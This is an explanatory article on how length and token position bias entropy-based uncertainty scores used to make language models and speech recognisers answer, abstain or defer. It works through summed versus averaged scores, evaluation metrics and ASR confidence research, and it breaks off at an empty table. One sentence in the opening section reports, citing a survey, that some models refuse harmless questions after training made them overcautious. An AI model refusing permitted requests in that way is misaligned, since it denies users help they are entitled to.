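# Length and position biases in entropy-based uncertainty signals for abstention and deferral

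## From token probabilities to a decision to answer, abstain or defer

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. An error is on average more likely when the probability is spread over many candidates than when nearly all of it is on one. Researchers in uncertainty quantification, the field that tries to measure how far people should trust a model's output, turn these probabilities into a score. Engineers use the score to decide whether the system should show the output to the user, abstain (decline to answer), or defer (pass the case to a stronger model or a person).

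The scores also vary with factors unrelated to whether the output is correct. Long outputs tend to get different scores from short ones, and a token's uncertainty can be more or less informative depending on its position. A system that answers whenever the score falls below a cutoff may therefore withhold good long answers and let bad short ones through, or the reverse.

Abstention and deferral matter most where a mistake does more harm than a delay. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva et al., 2024) gives the example of healthcare, where a system that abstains when unsure lets a human operator take over. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that an agent acting on an unchecked assumption can lose money or damage data, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong reply. But models can also abstain too often.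 The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2025) collects cases of models that refuse harmless questions after training made them too cautious. A useful uncertainty score therefore has to help a system withhold wrong answers without also withholding right ones.

### Token entropy and the probability of an output

Call the prompt $x$ and the output $y_1, \dots, y_L$. At step $l$ the model has the prompt and its own earlier tokens to go on, and it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_l(v)$. Token entropy measures how widely that probability spreads:

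$$H_l = -\sum_{v} p_l(v)\,\ln p_l(v)$$

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses this definition of entropy with the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat. Suppose only two tokens could come next. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33 nats. If both are 0.5, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for two tokens. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero.

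Entropy depends on the whole distribution, while a token's negative log-probability depends only on the probability of the token the model wrote. In the 0.9/0.1 case, the negative log-probability is 0.105 if the model writes the likely token and 2.303 if it writes the unlikely one. The entropy is the average of these two values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Computing it exactly requires the full distribution, which commercial interfaces may withhold. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) could get only the 20 most likely tokens at each step from OpenAI's models, and warns that this makes its entropy estimates less precise, particularly on tasks with short responses.

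The probability of a whole output follows from the chain rule. Multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the output's negative log-probability, or summed score, is 0.105 + 0.693 + 0.223, about 1.02. Dividing this by three, the number of tokens, gives the averaged, or length-normalised, score of 0.34.

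### Four steps from token scores to an action

The system first scores each token by its entropy or its negative log-probability. It then combines the token scores into one score for the output and compares that score with a threshold to decide whether to answer, abstain or defer.

There is no settled way to combine token-level uncertainties into one score. A classifier, which picks one label from a fixed set, avoids this problem because it produces a single distribution. The standard method for classifiers is Chow's rule (1970), which withholds the prediction if the probability of the chosen label is too low. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, note that this rule is remarkably hard to beat for classification. Generated text yields a sequence of distributions whose length varies. A sum, a mean, a maximum and a quantile are all reasonable ways to reduce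 that sequence to one number, but they can give different results. Gupta and colleagues show a translation from French in which a few tokens are highly uncertain, but the summed score is still fairly good because the many tokens around them are predictable. Scoring the translation by its most uncertain token would have flagged it.

Under the threshold rule, in the notation of *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the system answers if $s(x) \le \tau$ and abstains otherwise, where $s$ is the uncertainty score and $\tau$ the threshold. The three-token output above has a summed score of 1.02, so the system would answer at $\tau = 1.5$ and abstain at $\tau = 1$. An operator might set $\tau$ to keep errors under some limit or to stay within a budget. In a two-model cascade, every case goes to the small model first, so the average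 cost is the small model's cost plus the deferral rate times the large model's cost. If the large model costs ten times as much and the system defers a fifth of cases, the average is 3 times the small model's cost, compared with 10 times for sending every case directly to the large model.

Abstention means declining to answer. Wen and colleagues treat it as a spectrum, from a plain "I don't know" to a hedged or partial reply, and say it is warranted when the question has no answer, the model's confidence is too low, or the request conflicts with human values. Entropy scores are mainly relevant to confidence. Deferral means passing the case to a stronger model or to a person, and it becomes escalation when the case moves up a chain of review. A system can also restart the conversation. Khalid and colleagues' system tracks mean token entropy, the average of the token entropies over one reply.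 When this rises by more than a set amount from one turn to the next, the system has the model rewrite the user's messages as a single prompt and restarts the conversation from that prompt.

### Two meanings of "predictive entropy"

One name in this literature causes a good deal of confusion. In work that follows Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales, who studied uncertainty in generated sequences in 2020, predictive entropy is the entropy over whole possible answers to a question. Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers estimate it by sampling $K$ of them and averaging their summed scores:

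$$H(Y \mid x) \approx -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln P(y^{(k)} \mid x)$$

Shi and colleagues draw ten samples per question. Malinin and Gales proposed a length-normalised version of the entropy because sequence length affects it systematically, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) explains.

Other papers use "predictive entropy" for a token-level quantity. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses it for the entropy of the next-token distribution at one step, which is token entropy as defined above. Khalid and colleagues use it for mean token entropy. In *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), "average predictive entropy" is actually an averaged score, the mean negative log-probability of the tokens in a single response.

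The quantities can differ widely on the same question. Suppose the first token of a ten-token answer is equally likely to be either of two names, and the other nine tokens are then certain. There are two equally likely answers, so the entropy over whole answers is 0.69 nats. The mean token entropy is only 0.07 nats, because the average includes nine tokens with zero entropy. From here on, predictive entropy means entropy over whole answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, a variant that first groups sampled answers with the same meaning.

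### Measuring how well a score decides

Coverage and selective risk describe the performance of a system that sometimes abstains or defers. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If $C$ answers are correct and $E$ are wrong out of $N$ questions, coverage is $(C+E)/N$ and selective risk is $E/(C+E)$. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 80 of them wrong has 80% coverage and 10% selective risk. Lowering the uncertainty threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces risk if wrong answers tend to have higher uncertainty scores than correct ones. Selective risk is undefined for a system that always abstains, because the denominator is zero.

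Whether a 10% error rate is acceptable depends on how harmful an error is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives $1-t$ points for a correct answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where $t$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when errors are more harmful. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining only if the share of answers that are correct exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.9$ the system above scores zero, because its 720 correct answers gain 72 points and its 80 errors lose 72.

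Since moving the threshold changes both numbers, evaluators also want a measure that covers all thresholds at once. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, express it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct output gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct and two wrong answers make six such pairs, and if the correct answer has the lower score in five of them, the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Calculating AUROC requires labeling each output right or wrong, and evaluators usually do this with an automatic rule or another model, called the correctness function. When Santilli and colleagues swapped one correctness function for another, the ranking of uncertainty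 methods changed.

AUROC is a poor guide to performance at any particular operating point, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports error at fixed coverage. That error can depend heavily on how token scores are combined. When Qwen-7B answered 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice set about common misconceptions, the error rate was 44.4% with the averaged score and 37.5% with the summed score. The summed score is not always better, however. In the tests that Shi and colleagues ran on HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from several documents, the averaged score had the higher AUROC with one model (0.704 against 0.689) and the summed score was slightly ahead with another (0.796 against 0.791).

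Translations and summaries are seldom simply right or wrong, so for them many researchers prefer the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. Reject outputs one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and plot the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve is $A_{\text{score}}$. Rejecting at random gives $A_{\text{random}}$, and an oracle that always rejects the worst remaining output gives $A_{\text{oracle}}$. Then

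$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

If the area is 0.80 for the score, 0.70 for random rejection and 0.90 for the oracle, the PRR is 0.5. A PRR of 1 means the score does as well as the oracle, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it tends to reject the better outputs.

The LM-Polygraph benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues reports PRR by output length. For sequence probability, which ranks outputs exactly as the summed score does, PRR fell from 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 on outputs longer than 210 characters. For mean token entropy, it fell from 0.68 to 0.17. Length is probably not the only cause, because the length groups also differ in task. Multiple-choice answers in the benchmark are typically about three tokens long, while arithmetic solutions are typically well over a hundred.

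### Length bias and informative length

A single threshold treats two cases with the same score alike, which is reasonable only if both have the same chance of error. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) states this requirement in terms of ranking: a selective system performs only as well as its score orders inputs by likely correctness.

Length can change a summed score even when the model's confidence in each token stays the same. If every token has probability 0.95, a five-token answer scores 0.26 and a fifty-token answer scores 2.56, so a threshold of 1 would accept the short answer and reject the long one. A score has position bias when it depends on where the relevant tokens appear, in the output or in the prompt, for reasons unrelated to error. For example, high entropy on an answer's first word may only reflect the many acceptable ways to begin,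 while the same entropy on the number in a medicine's dose would be a serious warning. A score that weights all tokens equally does not distinguish between these cases.

A good uncertainty score can depend on length, because longer answers are sometimes more likely to be wrong. Length bias is the part of a score's dependence on length that does not reflect a difference in the chance of error. Suppose a hotel wants two notices translated, one reading "No smoking" and the other giving the breakfast hours in forty plain words. The longer notice is hardly more difficult, yet its summed score will be many times higher. Informative length is the part that does reflect a difference in the chance of error. When friends split a restaurant bill, dividing the total by four takes one step, while working out who had which dishes, with a discount and a tip, takes a dozen. Each step could introduce a mistake,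 so the longer working is more likely to end in a wrong figure, and a score that rises with length reflects that.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how score and quality change with length on real tasks, fitting a straight line to each in normalised units, using 2,000 examples per dataset. For German-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B on a 2014 test set, the summed score rose with length at a slope of 0.445. Quality, as estimated by the automatic metric COMET, had a slope of −0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If COMET judges long and short translations evenly, almost all of the rise in the score was therefore bias. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the summed score rose with a similar slope of 0.418, but accuracy fell with length at a slope of −0.277, so some of the rise was warranted.

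The type of task is only a rough guide to whether a score's dependence on length is a bias or reflects a real drop in quality. COMET quality fell with length on a 2019 test set for the same language pair (slope −0.176), so even in translation some of that dependence can be informative. An operator who removes all of it from a score will sometimes discard a real warning, but keeping all of it means holding back long answers that were fine.

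## Confidence in speech recognition: frames, words and utterances

Speech researchers had to deal with length before language models were in common use. A recogniser assigns probabilities to pieces of words, each tied to a fraction of a second of sound, but its users want to know whether a word or a whole sentence is right. Judging that requires combining many scores, and their number varies from case to case. Most of this work reports confidence rather than uncertainty, so low confidence corresponds to high uncertainty.

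### From frames to an utterance

A recogniser divides a recording into short slices called frames. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) uses a model whose frames last 80 milliseconds, so one second of speech gives about a dozen. The model turns frames into units, usually pieces of words, and joins the units into words. The words in one stretch of speech, such as a speaker's turn, make up an utterance. Since frames far outnumber units, the model has a special symbol, the blank, for outputting nothing.

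A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) model computes a probability for every unit and for the blank at each frame. The decoder then merges repeated units and drops the blanks. In an RNN-T (recurrent neural network transducer) model, the probabilities also depend on the units already output. The model stays on the same frame after outputting a unit and moves to the next frame after a blank.

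Suppose a speaker says "nine", and a CTC model outputs the unit "ni" on two frames, then a blank, then "ne". The system has to combine the two frame scores into one score for "ni", then combine the scores for "ni" and "ne" into one score for the word. If it accepts or rejects whole utterances, it also has to combine the word scores into one score for the utterance. Length bias can enter at any of these levels, because the number of frames depends on how slowly the person speaks, the number of units on how the vocabulary splits the word, and the number of words on how much the person says.

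Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, leave blanks out of the word score because blanks would mix in information about units the model had dropped. This also removes most of the length bias at the frame level, because an RNN-T model outputs each unit only once and a CTC model repeats it over just a few frames. If blanks counted, a pause could add many near-certain scores to an average and make a doubtful word look reliable.

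### Dividing by the maximum entropy

Entropy has a different maximum for each vocabulary size. With $V$ units the maximum is $\ln V$, which occurs when all units are equally likely. Laptev and Ginsburg compare two ways of turning an entropy $H$ into a confidence between 0 and 1, one linear and one exponential:

$$F_{\text{lin}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln V} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{exp}} = \frac{e^{-H} - e^{-\ln V}}{1 - e^{-\ln V}} = \frac{V e^{-H} - 1}{V - 1}$$

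If the model splits its probability equally between two candidates for a unit, then $H = \ln 2$. The linear confidence is 0.86 with a vocabulary of 128 units and 0.90 with 1,024, although the entropy is the same. The exponential confidence is 0.50 in both cases.

Neither formula cures overconfidence. Recognisers often give very high probabilities to wrong units, which leaves ordinary entropy little to work with. Laptev and Ginsburg therefore also use Tsallis entropy, which has an adjustable index $\alpha$:

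$$H_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\sum_{v} p_v^{\alpha} - 1\right)$$

Tsallis entropy becomes ordinary entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1. When $\alpha$ is below 1, small probabilities count for more. The maximum entropy is $(V^{1-\alpha}-1)/(1-\alpha)$, which replaces $\ln V$ in both formulas. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 1,024 and gives one unit a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The normalised maximum probability is 0.90. Exponential confidence is 0.72 with ordinary entropy and 0.52 with Tsallis entropy at $\alpha = 1/3$, the value that Laptev and Ginsburg preferred. Linear Tsallis confidence is 0.996, because the maximum entropy is so large that almost every real score is close to 1.

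The linear and exponential formulas rank units by doubt in the same way, since both preserve the order of the entropies. When Laptev and Ginsburg scored each word by its least confident unit, the two versions of Tsallis confidence were equally good at finding wrong words, but the exponential version made it easier to set a threshold. On a measure of how much of the range from 0 to 1 gives useful thresholds, it scored 30.7%, against 0.9% for the linear version. However, the exponential scores are poor probabilities. Their average gap between confidence and accuracy was 29 percentage points, against 3 for the linear version, so an operator should not read an exponential score of 0.5 as even odds.

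Vocabulary normalisation thus puts scores on a common scale, but it does nothing about the number of frames or units.

### Product, mean and minimum

If a word has six units, five with confidence 0.95 and one with 0.30, the product of the six scores is 0.23, the mean is 0.84 and the minimum is 0.30. If all six have confidence 0.95, the mean and the minimum are both 0.95, but the product is still only 0.74. Each unit with confidence below 1 lowers the product, so longer words tend to score worse. The mean can stay high despite one low score, while the minimum depends only on the lowest score. The minimum also tends to fall with length, though less steeply than the product, because each additional unit is another chance of a low score.

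Some penalty for length is justified if longer words are more often wrong. Laptev and Ginsburg counted errors on the easier test set of LibriSpeech, a corpus of read audiobooks:

| Units in the word | Words (CTC) | Wrong (CTC) | Words (RNN-T) | Wrong (RNN-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 25,576 | 1.1% | 40,310 | 1.0% |
| 3–4 | 15,316 | 2.0% | 9,220 | 3.3% |
| 5–6 | 8,771 | 3.3% | 2,827 | 4.2% |
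| More than 6 | 2,932 | 5.5% | 238 | 7.6% |

For the CTC model, this is close to what we would expect if each unit had its own 0.7% chance of being wrong. Rarity probably contributes too, because these vocabularies tend to split rare words into more pieces. In either case, the number of units in a word helps predict whether the word is wrong.

To compare the scores, Laptev and Ginsburg ran a CTC and an RNN-T model, both trained on LibriSpeech, and aligned the output with the reference transcripts. They excluded deleted words and labelled every remaining word right or wrong. Their main measure is the area under a precision-recall curve for wrong words. Precision is the share of flagged words that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that are flagged. For a random score, the area would roughly equal the share of wrong words, which is about 5% on test-other, the harder test set.

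On test-other with the CTC model, the product of maximum probabilities reached 32.4%, the mean of Tsallis confidences 45.2%, and the minimum of Tsallis confidences 47.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the entropy measure rather than from taking the minimum. On the easier test set, the mean scored higher than the minimum, 36.5% to 30.8%. The minimum mattered far more with the RNN-T model, scoring 47.2% on test-other against 32.6% for the mean. Laptev and Ginsburg conclude that the way of combining units matters less than the sensitivity of the unit score, which fits their CTC results better than their RNN-T results.

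They also fed the models pure noise, so any word in the output was hallucinated. With the threshold set to reject 5% of correct words on test-other, the minimum of Tsallis confidences caught 38% of the hallucinated words with the CTC model and 39% with the RNN-T model.

Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, had earlier recommended summing. They scored one recogniser's output on two LibriSpeech test sets, on TED talks and on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers. When they combined log-probabilities by sum, minimum or average, the average was the worst at finding wrong words on all four sets. The sum and the minimum were both significantly better than the average, but not significantly different from each other. Errors again rose with the number of tokens in a word, and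 Oneață and colleagues concluded that ignoring length is harmful.

Summing entropies worked less well at first, because entropies are larger than log-probabilities and the sum penalised long words too heavily. Oneață and colleagues fixed this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number learned from separate data before they are converted to probabilities. On the TED talks, this raised the area for wrong words from 35.0% to 42.2% and moved the sum from last to first among the three ways of combining entropies. The two papers disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Summing log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and Laptev and Ginsburg also found that the product worked best for maximum probability and ordinary entropy. They preferred the minimum only for the more sensitive Tsallis score.

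Other ways of combining token scores also beat the mean in tests with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a transcription system for lectures and interviews, reports that the minimum and the sum did about equally well and both beat the mean. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025), the minimum beat the mean, sum, product and maximum on Whisper's raw probabilities. When Aggarwal and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper to output confidence directly, the score of a word's last token worked best. This may be because the model computes that score with the whole word available.

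A small network can also learn how much length should count. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, train one on five features of each word, including its number of tokens. When the token count was removed, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of similarly scored words grew from 8.2 to 17.2 percentage points. The average gap stayed at 0.35 points and AUROC barely changed, so token count seems to matter for a small group of words with unusual scores.

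Entropy has since become a baseline for trained detectors. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, tested the mean of Tsallis confidences on clean recordings of financial calls. With thresholds that wrongly flagged about 4% of correct words, this measure found 24% of the wrong words and their trained detector found 58%. Entropy is of little use when a model transcribes a technical term wrongly with high confidence. Parashar and colleagues found a similar gap on recordings of meetings made with distant microphones. When 70% of flagged tokens had to be real errors, Tsallis entropy found 4% of the errors and their trained scorer found 32.5%. On dinner-party recordings with only 0.7 hours of training data, though, entropy found slightly more errors than the scorer, 11% compared with 10%. The test was also hard for entropy because the errors included words missing from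 the transcript.

### Words that leave no score

A speech recogniser can substitute one word for another, insert a word nobody said, or delete a word that was spoken. The word error rate is the total number of these errors divided by the number of words spoken. Substituted and inserted words appear in the transcript with probabilities attached, but a deleted word has no token, so it can't be scored. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) describes a recogniser that skipped eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words.

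Laptev and Ginsburg removed deletions before scoring, as Jia and Van hamme still did in 2026. Their results therefore show how well a score sorts the words that appear in the transcript.

Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a network that processes the transcript in both directions to estimate, for each word, whether the recogniser dropped anything before the next one. Its inputs include the word's duration and any silence on either side. On telephone speech in Swahili, Tagalog and Georgian, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.74 for detecting these deletions, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for telling right words from wrong ones. The network predicts only whether words are missing at each point, not how many.

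*Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2021) instead predicts how many words were deleted in each gap. Its model treats that count as a Poisson variable, the standard choice for counts, and learns its mean. It also learns to label each word as correct, substituted or inserted, and to estimate whether the whole utterance is free of errors. In one synthetic address, the recogniser dropped the street name "Upsal" and then wrote "absolut" where the speaker had said "at". A model trained only on words gave "absolut" a confidence of 0.62, while the model trained on all three tasks gave it 0.24.

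Newer systems look for deletions in the audio itself. Peng and colleagues trained a detector that examines each frame on which the recogniser output nothing and judges whether it contained speech. It found 92% of deletions when the researchers had cut pieces out of the sound, but only 24% under heavy echo, which blurs the boundaries between sounds. Parashar and colleagues collect evidence from the frames the decoder passed over while waiting to output the next token. For each token they estimate the probability $e$ of an error that clearer audio would fix, the probability $d$ that such an error is a deletion, and the number $\ell$ of missing words. The expected number of errors is then

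$$m = e\,[(1-d) + d\,\ell]$$

With $e = 0.6$, $d = 0.5$ and $\ell = 4$, this is 1.5. When the expected errors in a stretch of speech outweigh the penalty for interrupting, the system asks the speaker to repeat that stretch, which is a form of deferral to a person. In simulations on the meeting recordings, these requests removed 16% of word errors when the replies came from close microphones and 23% when they came from a synthetic voice.

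### From word confidences to an utterance

The obvious way to score an utterance is to average the confidences of its words. Qiu and colleagues point out that this estimates the share of transcribed words that are correct, which can be very different from the word error rate. Imagine a transcript of 100 words, all correct, from which 50 others are missing. Even a perfect word score averages 1. The speaker said 150 words, however, so the word error rate is 50/150, or 33%. To estimate it, Qiu and colleagues use

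$$\widehat{\text{WER}} = \frac{\hat D + \hat I + \hat S}{L + \hat D - \hat I}$$

where $\hat D$, $\hat I$ and $\hat S$ are the expected deletions, insertions and substitutions and $L$ is the number of words in the transcript. The denominator estimates how many words the speaker really said.

A threshold on average word confidence can favour transcripts with missing words. Ragni and colleagues ranked recordings by average word confidence, weighted by word duration, and kept only the highest. Raising the threshold to about 0.8 reduced every kind of error, but raising it further increased deletions. They then used a Swahili recogniser built for telephone speech to transcribe radio broadcasts, and trained a new recogniser on the quarter of the transcripts with the highest confidence. On a separate set of broadcasts, the new recogniser had a slightly lower total error rate than the old one (42.0%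 against 43.7%), but its deletion rate was higher (25.5% against 19.0%). Subtracting predicted deletions from the confidence before selecting transcripts reduced the new recogniser's deletion rate modestly, to 23.7%.

Averaging word confidences also hides the effect of utterance length, even when there are no deletions. If each word has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a ten-word utterance has a 60% chance of being entirely right and a thirty-word utterance has a 21% chance. The average confidence is 0.95 for both. That average is useful to someone correcting the transcript by hand, because it predicts the work per word, but it is misleading for a system that acts on a spoken command and needs every word to be right.

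On Google's voice searches, Qiu and colleagues measured how well different scores separated error-free utterances from the rest. Averaging the word confidences gave an AUROC of 0.765, and adding deletion prediction raised it only to 0.767. The full model's direct estimate of whether the utterance was error-free reached 0.810. Training on the whole utterance therefore helped much more than predicting deletions when ranking these short searches. Deletion prediction was more useful for estimating the word error rate, where it reduced the typical error of the estimate from 0.226 to 0.216.

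Systems still use average confidence to decide how to handle an utterance. *SURE-Voice* (2026) describes a filter for spoken questions that runs before a language model answers them. It averages the highest token probability at each step of Whisper's transcription and abstains if the result is below 0.65. If nineteen tokens in a twenty-token question have probability 0.95 and the one that matters has 0.10, the average is 0.91 and the filter accepts the question. The threshold kept 89 of 90 usable recordings in development, so it rarely rejects good audio, and it may well suit its main purpose of stopping noise and silence. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) tests a rule that sends a sentence to a language model for correction if the geometric mean of its word confidences is below a threshold. It also tests a rule that sends the sentence if any single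 word falls below the threshold. The first rule uses the length-normalised product of the word confidences and the second uses their minimum, so the choice between averaging and taking the minimum also arises at the sentence level.

*RAS* (2026) proposes that recognisers abstain only on the doubtful segments of an utterance and transcribe the rest, and introduces a metric that rewards this. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead accepts or rejects whole utterances, without using token probabilities. For dialogue, it accepts an utterance if two recognisers produce identical text and a language model does not flag that text as odd. For Dutch children, this gave 40.5% coverage with a selective risk of 2.6%, whereas the better recogniser alone got 24.7% of all utterances wrong. An exact match becomes harder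 with every added word, so this rule probably favours short utterances too.

Longer utterances can have lower error rates per word than shorter ones. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that confidence rose with utterance length for angry, neutral and sad speech, in line with the trend in word error rate. More context may help the recogniser choose between similar-sounding words. A correction based on the assumption that longer utterances are riskier would have shifted these scores in the wrong direction.

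### What carries over to text generation

Language models also output pieces of words, so the same choice between product, mean and minimum applies. Vocabulary size also matters when a system compares entropies from two models. With 100,000 tokens, linear normalisation gives a confidence of 0.94 to an even choice between two candidates. *Pisets* notes that Whisper can write "cat" as different token sequences, which split the probability of the spoken word. In text, whole sentences with the same meaning split probability in the same way.

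A text model outputs a token at every step, so it has no equivalent of frames and blanks. This simplifies the arithmetic but removes the evidence that speech researchers use to find deletions. If a summary leaves out a drug's side effects, there is no low-confidence token where the warning should have been, and no stretch of unexplained audio to reveal the omission. A checker can still compare a summary or a translation with its source, but an open question may have no source to compare with.

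A transcript also has roughly one correct wording, so uncertainty about the next word usually means uncertainty about what the speaker said, whereas in text generation it may only reflect a choice between two equally good phrasings. *Decoding Strategies for Diffusion-Based ASR* (2026) compares speech recognition with arithmetic, summarisation and translation in language models that fill in tokens in order of confidence. At thresholds from 0.85 to 0.95, every speech dataset had a larger share of high-confidence tokens than any text task. A threshold tuned on transcripts would therefore flag too much ordinary prose. Even for language models that take audio as input, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as unclear whether uncertainty methods developed for text remain effective.

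Speech recognition differs most from language model generation in what determines the length of the output. A transcript's length depends mainly on what the speaker said, while a language model can answer the same question in five words or five hundred. Two correct answers to one question can therefore get very different summed scores, which seldom happens with two correct transcripts of one recording.

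## How adding or averaging token scores ties uncertainty to length

Most systems score a whole answer by adding up or averaging its token scores. Adding tends to make long answers look uncertain, while averaging tends to make them look reliable.

### Why a sum grows with every token

The summed score of an output with $L$ tokens is

$$S = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln p_l(y_l)$$

A probability is never above 1, so $-\ln p$ is never negative, and each new token either raises the sum or, if the model was completely certain of it, leaves the sum unchanged. When the model samples its tokens, the expected rise at step $l$ is the token entropy $H_l$. If entropy stays near some level $h$, the sum over $L$ tokens is roughly $hL$. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses averaged scores because of this linear growth, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation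 of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that this growth makes short answers automatically less uncertain than long ones.

With a threshold $\tau$ on the sum, an output of $L$ tokens passes only if its average score per token is at most $\tau/L$. At $\tau = 1.5$, a three-token answer passes if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.61. A 30-token answer needs 0.95, and a 300-token answer needs 0.995. Few models could maintain a mean of 0.995 over a page of ordinary prose, so this system would almost never show a long answer.

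Machine translation researchers encountered this problem before anyone used such scores for abstention. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) studied systems that search for the translation with the highest total probability. Every added word lowers that total, so an empty translation can score higher than a good one. A search that keeps few candidates at each step usually discards the empty translation early, but a search that keeps many retains it. When a Russian–English system kept 1,000 candidates at each step, 37.3% of its translations were empty. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, was 3.7, compared with 24.9 with ten candidates.

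Dividing by length raised the score of the wide search to 25.3, and adding a fixed reward for each word raised it to 25.7. The reward is 0.56 nats per word, so only words with a probability below about 0.57 count against a translation. Both corrections work for choosing between translations of one sentence. Setting an abstention threshold is harder because it requires comparing answers to different questions, which can differ in length for good reasons.

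### Why an average hides a doubtful token

Averaging stops this growth. Thirty tokens with probability 0.95 get the same averaged score as three. But the average also gives every token a weight of $1/L$, whatever the token contributes to the answer. Say $k$ tokens carry the answer and have a mean score of $a$, while the other $L-k$ tokens have a mean score of $b$. The averaged score is then

$$\bar S = \frac{k}{L}\,a + \left(1 - \frac{k}{L}\right) b$$

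If the answer gets longer while $k$ stays the same, $k/L$ shrinks towards zero and the average approaches $b$. This effect, called dilution, leaves the score measuring how predictable the surrounding words are.

Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, illustrate the problem with a question about which planet people call the Red Planet. Only the word "Mars" answers it. If each word is one token, and the model gives "Mars" a probability of 0.5 and is certain of every other word, the averaged score is 0.69 for "Mars", 0.14 for "Mars is the Red Planet" and 0.10 for "Mars is known as the Red Planet". The summed score is 0.69 for all three. The sum is the better measure here because the model is equally unsure of the planet each time. Bakman and colleagues keep the averaging but give more weight to the phrases that matter most to the answer.

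A threshold on the average has the opposite fault to a threshold on the sum, because the total score it allows grows with length. At a threshold of 0.1 nats per token, a 30-token answer can have a summed score of up to 3 nats and a 300-token answer up to 30. The 300-token answer could pass even if the model gave one token a probability of about one in ten trillion, provided it was certain of the other 299.

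Averaging also makes scores vary less for long answers than for short ones, because chance variation in token scores partly cancels out over many tokens. If token scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaged scores would have a standard deviation of 0.29 for three-token answers and 0.03 for 300-token answers. Short answers would then have both the highest and the lowest averages. A system that withheld only the few answers with the highest averages would withhold mostly short ones, even if short and long answers were wrong equally often.

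The number of tokens depends partly on how the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, happens to divide each word. In the grammar tests in *Under the Influence* (2026), the tokeniser splits "only" into "on" and "ly" but leaves "even" whole. The paper therefore argues that dividing by length replaces one bias with another that depends on tokenisation. Once the first piece of a word is given, the second is often almost certain. A word with probability 0.2 scores 1.61 as one token. If it is split into pieces with probabilities 0.2 and 1, the sum is still 1.61 but the average is only 0.80. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports a bias in this direction when models choose between singular and plural verbs. After the early stages of training, two-token singular forms always had a higher mean log-probability than one-token plural forms.

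An averaged score is no longer a probability. If a model can give only two answers, one of a single token and one of ten, and each has probability 0.5, length normalisation turns these into 0.5 and 0.93, which add up to 1.43. An operator can still use such scores to rank answers, but 0.93 is not the chance that the model would give the ten-token answer.

### Three answers and three rankings

An invented example shows both effects. A system has answered three questions, and its operator wants it to show the one correct answer and withhold the two wrong ones.

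| Answer | Token probabilities | Summed score | Averaged score | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
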